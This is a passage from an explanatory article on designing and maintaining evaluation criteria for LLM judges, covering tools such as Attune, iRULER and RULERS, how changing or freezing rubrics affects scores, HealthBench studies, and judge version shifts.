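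The criteria in Attune therefore describe the scores more than they determine them. According to the published algorithm, when someone adds a criterion, Attune labels every record but doesn't change the comparisons. The surgeon who added the patient's age would have seen no change in the scores until he gave an instruction that used it. Deleting a criterion affects the scores more directly, because Attune discards the comparisons that cited it. Chopra and colleagues warn that the criteria are useful patterns, not explanations of why the model preferred one record to another.

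The table compares Attune with GEPA, a program that uses a scoring prompt's errors to improve it. Both received the same simulated feedback. Each percentage is the share of scores that exactly matched the experts' scores, first for GEPA's prompts and then for Attune.

| Feedback | Triaging patients (1–4) | Scoring essays (1–6) | Matching products to a search (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 → 60 | 12 → 18 | 54 → 56 |
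| One correct example for each score | 46 → 63 | 31 → 43 | 54 → 57 |
| The correct spread of scores | 44 → 58 | 46 → 61 | 52 → 64 |
| Written scoring rules | 78 → 86 | 41 → 58 | 56 → 62 |

Attune did better in all 12 comparisons, but some of the results are still poor. Experts gave about 52% of the essays a 4, so giving every essay a 4 would have beaten six of the eight essay results. In triage, Attune's biggest advantage (24 points) came when it had no feedback, so that advantage must come from comparing patients in pairs and not from anything a user could do. The researchers translated the written scoring rules into Attune's criteria by hand, so part of the gain in the last row may be due to their skill.

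These results measure only the scores. The researchers examined the criteria separately by repeating the process with four language models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sets of criteria overlapped by 0.84 for triage but only 0.53 for essays. Criteria that come from the data evidently also depend on which model is used.

### When people agree on the criteria but not on the score

The eight experts who tried Attune rated both the quality of its scores and their control over them at 4 out of 5 on average. They had no other tool to compare it with, so the ratings don't show that Attune was better than an ordinary prompt.

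They disagreed about how to combine criteria. Attune's rules join criteria with "and". The emergency surgeon wanted more complicated rules of this kind, since the same sign can mean different things in different patients. He said altered consciousness matters more in an alcohol overdose than in an injury. A teaching assistant found such rules unnatural for essays and wanted to add and subtract points instead, for example two points for reflecting on personal experience and minus one for each grammatical error.

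The choice can lead two teachers to give different grades even when they agree on every criterion and on whether each essay meets it. Suppose one essay reflects on personal experience but contains a grammatical error, and another has no reflection and no errors. Under the teaching assistant's point system, the first essay scores 1 and the second scores 0. A rule that a good essay must have reflection and no errors would reject both.

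Chopra and colleagues suggest that future tools should let people choose how criteria combine. A team without such a tool can write the choice down. For example, the support manager could specify that a reply containing a false promise fails, however polite it is, while a clumsy greeting only counts against a reply.

### Feedback on the rubric itself

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to assess both a person's rubric and the writing it is for. GPT-4.1 grades the rubric with a "rubric-of-rubrics", which covers whether the criteria suit the task, the levels are distinct, and the wording is descriptive. Users can ask why their rubric got its level and why it didn't get a higher one. They can also ask for an example rubric that would reach the higher level, and replace their own with it in one click.

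In an experiment, 36 people at a university each wrote two rubrics from scratch, one for social media advertisements and one for student speeches. A third got an overall score, a general comment and a chat window. Another third got the chat window and their results on each part of the rubric-of-rubrics, without explanations. The rest used iRULER. A language model then scored the finished rubrics out of 100 in two ways.

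| Feedback while writing | Scored with the rubric-of-rubrics | Scored without it |
|---|---|---|
| General comment | 78.4 | 76.8 |
| Results without explanations | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| iRULER | 86.3 | 83.1 |

iRULER's advantage was statistically significant in both columns. Unlike the EvalLM study, this experiment didn't rely on people's opinions of their own criteria. But the scores in the first column are partly circular, because iRULER had coached people on the same rubric-of-rubrics and offered them model answers. The second column is more persuasive, since it shows an advantage of about six points without that rubric. Even so, a language model may favour rubrics that a language model helped to write.

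The researchers checked the model's scores against those of two writing tutors and found close agreement, but the tutors scored essays, not rubrics. Nobody used the finished rubrics to grade advertisements or speeches, so it isn't known whether two people would agree with each other more often when using an iRULER rubric than when using one of the others.

Six other people used iRULER to write a rubric, apply it to a text and revise both, averaging 1.9 rounds of revision. One noticed that his "Organization" criterion was also causing the tool to correct grammar, so he decided to narrow it to structure. EvalGen made this kind of revision difficult. iRULER made it easier, but another participant said that judging the rubric and the essay together felt like "my brain was splitting in two".

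### Do suggestions anchor people?

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If it affects how people write criteria, someone who starts from a model's list may never find out what they would have written themselves.

People use suggestions when they have them. In the EvalLM study, participants revised 79% of their final criteria with the tool's suggestions, and at least 70% of final criteria in both the full and manual versions came from the dictionary. But they took a suggestion from only 31% of the automatic reviews. One participant said the tool encouraged her to think of more qualities to evaluate. The only participant who preferred the manual version said it let her use her own ideas, whereas with the full version she "kept worrying about the evaluations".

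Eight of the nine EvalGen participants were pleasantly surprised that the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. GPT-4 may have guessed well, or people may have decided what they wanted after reading the list. Good guesses don't explain as easily why participants usually kept the type of check that EvalGen proposed, even on the rare occasions when it made no sense, such as using an LLM judge to count words. All nine could write code and presumably knew that an LLM judge was the wrong tool for that.

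Some of the experts who used Attune became more confident in its list of criteria after adding one of their own and seeing that no record met it. This is weak evidence that the list was complete, because the model may have misunderstood the new criterion, and even if it didn't, one unnecessary addition doesn't show that nothing else is missing. The researchers say that Attune can't guarantee a complete list because it finds only qualities that appear in the records. If none of a chatbot's replies mentions a refund date, for example, comparing them is unlikely to suggest that they should.

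Another problem can arise when the same model writes the criteria and produces the outputs. If it leaves the refund date out of an output, it may also leave it out of the criteria. *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners were concerned about such "circularity risks".

Suggestions also have benefits. One EvalGen participant said they cured his "writer's block", and an iRULER user learned that two of her criteria overlapped. We can't tell from these studies whether the benefits outweigh the anchoring, because none of them compared people who saw suggestions immediately with people who wrote their own list first. Until someone makes that comparison, the cautious approach is to write a rough list before looking at the model's. This takes a few minutes, and the differences between the two lists are worth reading whichever list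 is better.

### Keeping a record of changes

People who revise their criteria need a record of earlier versions. EvalLM automatically saves the prompts, criteria and evaluations from each session, so a user can click on an old result and see how the criterion was worded at the time. Attune saves a snapshot after every change. In the MetricMate study, one participant wanted versions so they could try different priorities among the criteria.

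These features record what changed but, as the papers describe them, not why. A shared document can do both. An entry for the refund chatbot might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old criterion | The reply offers only what the refund policy allows |
| New criterion | The reply offers only what the refund policy allows or a manager has approved in the conversation |
| Output that prompted the change | A reply that repeated a discount the manager had already promised |
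| Source of the idea | Support manager, before seeing the LLM judge's verdict |

A colleague can use the third row to read the reply and decide whether it justified an exception. The last row shows whether the manager changed the criterion because of something she noticed or because the judge persuaded her to.

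## What happens to scores when criteria change, or are frozen?

Recording a change to a criterion lets colleagues see what happened, but it doesn't make the old scores comparable with the new ones. Two EvalGen participants relaxed "all the entities are proper nouns" to "most of them are". In an invented example, a team makes the same change and has 100 outputs from January. In 60 of them every entity is a proper noun, in 25 most but not all are, and in the other 15 half or fewer are. The pass rate rises from 60% under the old criterion to 85% under the new one, although the model and its outputs are the same.

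By March the team has a new prompt and 100 new outputs.

| | Pass rate under "all" | Pass rate under "most" |
|---|---|---|
| January outputs | 60% | 85% |
| March outputs | 55% | 80% |

If the team grades the January outputs under "all" and the March outputs under "most", its chart rises from 60% to 80% and the new prompt looks like an improvement. But within either column, the new prompt scores five points lower than the old one.

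Changing the criterion can also reverse a ranking. For example, a rival model might produce 100 outputs, of which 70 contain only proper nouns and another 5 contain mostly proper nouns. It would beat the January outputs under "all" (70% to 60%) but lose to them under "most" (75% to 85%).

The January grades are out of date too, and so is any LLM judge that the team tuned to match them. A judge that reproduces those grades perfectly agrees with the new criterion on only 75 of the 100 outputs. It wrongly fails 25 of the 85 good ones, a false failure rate of 29%. It still catches all 15 bad outputs, so a team that tracks only coverage wouldn't notice the problem. Adding the March grades to the tuning data wouldn't help, because the same kind of output would be graded bad in January and good in March.

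### A real case

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured a similar effect on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical conversations with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Some criteria award all their points if a reply does "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split each of these into separate criteria that shared the points equally, and had the same LLM judge regrade the same replies. A reply that did one of four listed things earned full marks before the split and a quarter of them afterwards.

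On the conversations with such a criterion, average scores fell by 8.2 to 15.9 points out of 100, depending on the model and the judge. Splitting criteria that demanded "all of the following" raised scores by 18.9 points on the conversations it affected, because replies could now earn partial credit. A stricter judge alone would not explain both changes, since it would have lowered scores in both cases.

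The ranking of six models didn't change. A stable ranking is enough for someone who only wants to pick the best model, though the proper-noun example shows that it isn't guaranteed. It doesn't help a team that releases a product only when the product scores above 80%. The study also doesn't show which version of the criteria was better, since a physician who wrote "at least one of" may have meant that.

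### Keeping scores comparable

The most direct remedy is to regrade the old outputs, in this case the 40 from January that failed the stricter criterion. This is possible only if the team kept the outputs and someone has time to regrade them.

A judge regrading an answer shouldn't see its earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which LLM judges received an answer along with an invented earlier score, always below the pass mark. It concludes that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence. The judges were also told that the answer was a revision, so the earlier score may not explain the whole effect.

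Grading each criterion separately reduces the work of regrading. If one of ten criteria changes, the team can keep the grades for the other nine. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a grading tool that makes a separate call for each combination of judge and criterion. Three judges and ten criteria take 30 calls per output, but changing one criterion requires repeating only three.

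Separate calls also reduce the halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression influences the score for each quality. Separate calls halved the effect in a test reported in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of 12 LLM judges and 2,377 student essays.

Putting version numbers on rubrics and scores takes almost no effort and at least makes it clear which scores are comparable. Criteria can also be linked to their sources. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with 6,411 criteria, where every criterion containing a medical claim links to a passage in a particular version of a guideline or other source. When a guideline changes, the researchers can look up which criteria to recheck, although they haven't yet tried this with a real revision. A company could link its refund criteria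 to its refund policy in the same way. The links wouldn't help when a grader changes her mind about tone, because no document has changed.

Another remedy is a fixed reference set, a batch of outputs that the team regrades at intervals to check whether the grades change. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges and found that the newer judge's scores had shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that upgraded its judge could have mistaken such a shift for a sharp decline in its students' writing. Adjusting each judge's scores to match a sample of human scores almost eliminated the false decline. Regrading just 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100.

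A reference set is cheap, but it ages. January's outputs can't show how a judge handles a fault that first appeared in March.

Finally, a team can score new outputs under both versions of the rubric for a while, as in the table of January and March outputs. This doubles the grading, but it separates the effect of the criterion (25 points up) from the effect of the prompt (5 points down). For a team with an LLM judge, this is probably the best value of these remedies, since a second run usually costs little. A team with human graders could score only a random sample under both versions.

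### Fixing the criteria in advance

The alternative is to settle the criteria before testing and then keep them fixed. Most benchmarks work this way, including HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compare HealthBench with their own Chinese medical benchmark in *ClinConsensus*. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

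Each criterion has a point value, which is negative if the criterion describes something a reply shouldn't do. GPT-4.1 checks whether a reply meets each criterion, and the score is the reply's total points divided by the maximum possible.

Rubrics like these take a long time to write. Zheng and colleagues report that each case in their own benchmark, with its 30 criteria, took physicians 8 to 16 hours to write and another 2 to 4 to review. Few teams could rewrite thousands of cases whenever somebody noticed a new kind of fault.

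To check the grading, OpenAI also collected 60,896 judgements from 186 of the physicians about whether replies met 34 criteria that many conversations share. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. At least one physician disagreed with the others in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other.

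The physicians disagreed mostly about particular cases. The criterion they were applying explained less than 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed, so a few badly worded criteria can't be the main cause. They disagreed much more often when the conversation left out important context or was ambiguously phrased.

This check supports using GPT-4.1 as a grader. It is weaker evidence about the rubrics, because physicians can agree that a reply meets a criterion without thinking the criterion is a good one. The check also excludes criteria written for a single conversation.

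Freezing a rubric also preserves its mistakes. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that people weighted HealthBench's criteria by hand without explaining why one mattered more than another. *Position* (2026), a critique of medical AI research, used a language model to compare the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines. It found support for 881 and a contradiction for 28. The critique allows for an error rate of up to 3%, or about 30 of the 985 clinical criteria. Many of the 28 contradictions could therefore be false alarms.

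The benefit of freezing criteria is that every model faces the same test. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year. If the criteria had changed during that year, it would be hard to tell how much the models had improved. Freezing also stops evaluators from adjusting the criteria after seeing which model wins. Zhao and colleagues fixed their criteria, weights and grading procedure on 1 May 2026, before they ran any models.

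### What a frozen rubric misses

A rubric can only penalise the faults its criteria cover. To test how much this matters, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took answers from OpenAI's o3, had another model insert one medical error into each, and scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. There were 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose or a treatment unsafe for the patient. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in about 80% of their reviews they thought the error would change the patient's diagnosis or care.

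On HealthBench, the most common result was a tie between the original answer and the one with the added error. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results as the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the share of ties. Guessing would give 0.5, and HealthBench's rubrics got 0.599. A hypothetical rubric would get about the same result if it scored the original higher in 30 of 100 pairs, the faulty answer higher in 10, and the two equally in the other 60.

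The rubrics were better at catching errors a physician could foresee, such as telling someone with worrying symptoms to wait. They often missed wrong doses, since nobody can list every wrong number a model might produce.

Adding criteria helped when the researchers knew what to look for. The judge model caught 90.6% of the invented studies and statistics when given a criterion about fabricated evidence. But it also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended.

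The researchers inserted these errors deliberately, so the study shows what rubrics can miss but doesn't measure how often models make such mistakes. It still suggests how a frozen rubric could mislead people about newer models. If a new model makes fewer of the mistakes physicians foresaw in 2025 but more of the ones they didn't, its score will rise even if its answers are no safer.

The same problem affects training when developers use rubric scores as rewards, because the reward does not penalize errors that no criterion covers. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that fixed rubrics approximate complex goals poorly, which led researchers to try rubrics that adapt during training.

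A team can combine a frozen rubric with a changing one by keeping a core set of criteria fixed for comparisons over time and putting newly discovered faults in a supplement with its own score. If the core score rises while the supplement's score falls, the model has improved mainly on the faults the team already knew about.

### Does a clearer rubric get a better judgement?

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used five LLM judges from three companies to test whether clearer rubric wording makes grades more accurate. They found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them, using examples of the disagreements. For comparison, they also had it rewrite an equal number of other clauses. They gave it no human grades.

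The table shows how rewriting the disputed clauses changed agreement. The two columns use different measures, so only the direction and rough size of the changes are comparable.

| Texts graded | Agreement among judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench replies | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Conversations based on given facts | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Only the first figure met the study's standard for a real effect. On the news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Rewriting the other clauses left agreement almost unchanged, so the choice of clauses mattered. The study did not detect the judges coming any closer to the human experts, but a small improvement is still possible because the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from −0.037 to 0.021. The HealthBench result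 is weak evidence either way, because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the items.

In the EvalGen study's hashtag dispute, if an editor rewrote "no hashtags" as a ban on the # character, every judge could apply the rule the same way, but P5, who meant something else by "no hashtags", would still disagree with all of them. Han and Kim suggest using disagreements to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small number of human grades or the original instructions to decide what each clause should mean. This seems right, since the judges' scores can't show which meaning the author intended.

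A judge may also misapply a clear criterion. While preparing their experiment, Han and Kim tried a criterion that a reply meets only if it contains no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that one reply contained such questions and should fail, but then marked the criterion as met.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of failure on a larger scale in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with replies from two models, and had a language model reverse the meaning of a criterion for each. The judge should then have reversed its verdict, but it kept the same verdict for 83.2% of one model's replies and 67.8% of the other's.

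The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so current judges may do much better. Some of the unchanged verdicts may also have been correct. For example, if "tells the patient to go to hospital" becomes "tells the patient to stay at home", a reply that does neither should fail both criteria. Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversed criteria by hand but acknowledge that ambiguous rubrics may have contributed to a related result.

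Still, a judge may not follow a revised criterion. A team can test this on the January outputs. When the criterion changes from "all" to "most", the judge should change its verdict on 25 particular outputs and keep its verdicts on the other 75.

### When the judge changes and the criteria don't

Scores can also change without criteria drift, because a judge interprets the same rubric differently from one run to the next. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, call this "rubric execution drift". It can happen when someone rephrases the prompt, reorders the criteria, changes the output format or switches models.

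Their system, RULERS, tries to prevent this in three steps:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist with rules about what counts as evidence. RULERS locks the checklist and stores a hash, a short code that would reveal any later edit.
2. For each text, the judge marks every item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. Where possible, the system checks that the evidence follows the rules.
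3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts with human scores, converts the results to the scale that people used.

With GPT-4o as the judge, RULERS reached an agreement of 0.71 with human scores on a set of student essays, compared with 0.49 for the best of four other methods. Unlike those methods, RULERS adjusts its scores to match people's, which gave it an advantage, although Hong and colleagues report that the adjustment alone doesn't explain the difference. RULERS did worse than some of the other methods when Llama models judged summaries.

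Locking a checklist doesn't prevent criteria drift. If P5 had locked the hashtag criterion before grading any outputs, RULERS would have consistently applied the wrong interpretation. If the team then changed its mind, it would need a new checklist and probably new human scores, because the existing 200 reflect the old standard.

Replacing the judge can change which texts score highest, as well as raise or lower scores overall. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same rubric. If a team had selected the top 30% of proposals, switching to the newer version would have replaced between 37% and 59% of the selection. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each one.

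Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a small reference set before using it. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it. If it ranks the outputs differently from the old judge, the team should rescore its old outputs with it. If it is only stricter or more lenient overall, adjusting the scores is enough. The reference set needs to include ordinary cases, because one new judge looked much stricter on a set that included specially constructed proposals than on a larger pool of ordinary ones.

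These causes call for different tests on outputs that the team has already graded:

| Possible cause | Test | If the grades change |
|---|---|---|
| The person's standard has changed | The person regrades without seeing the old grades | Revise the criterion and regrade |
| The judge's interpretation is unstable | The same judge grades with the criteria reordered or reworded | Lock the wording and format |
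| The team has replaced the judge | Both judges grade with the same prompt | Adjust the scores, rescore or reject the new judge |

Before running any of these tests, the team should repeat the grading with nothing altered, to see how many grades change by chance.

### Reporting the changes

Readers of a published score usually can't run these tests, so they depend on what the evaluators disclose. LLJ Cards, the documentation guidelines by Chehbouni and colleagues, contain 45 questions for people who use LLM judges. One is "Have you made any changes to the evaluation criteria following the LLJ tuning?" The next is what the stopping criterion was. Another is whether the evaluation will change over time and, if so, how its owners plan to maintain or retire it.

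The first question should also cover changes people make to their criteria while grading by hand, before they tune a judge. The team with the proper-noun criterion could give a more useful answer than "yes": "We relaxed the criterion from 'all' to 'most' after grading 100 outputs. This raised the pass rate for the same outputs from 60% to 85%. We stopped revising when we checked 60 new random outputs and found only faults that our criteria already covered, if any."
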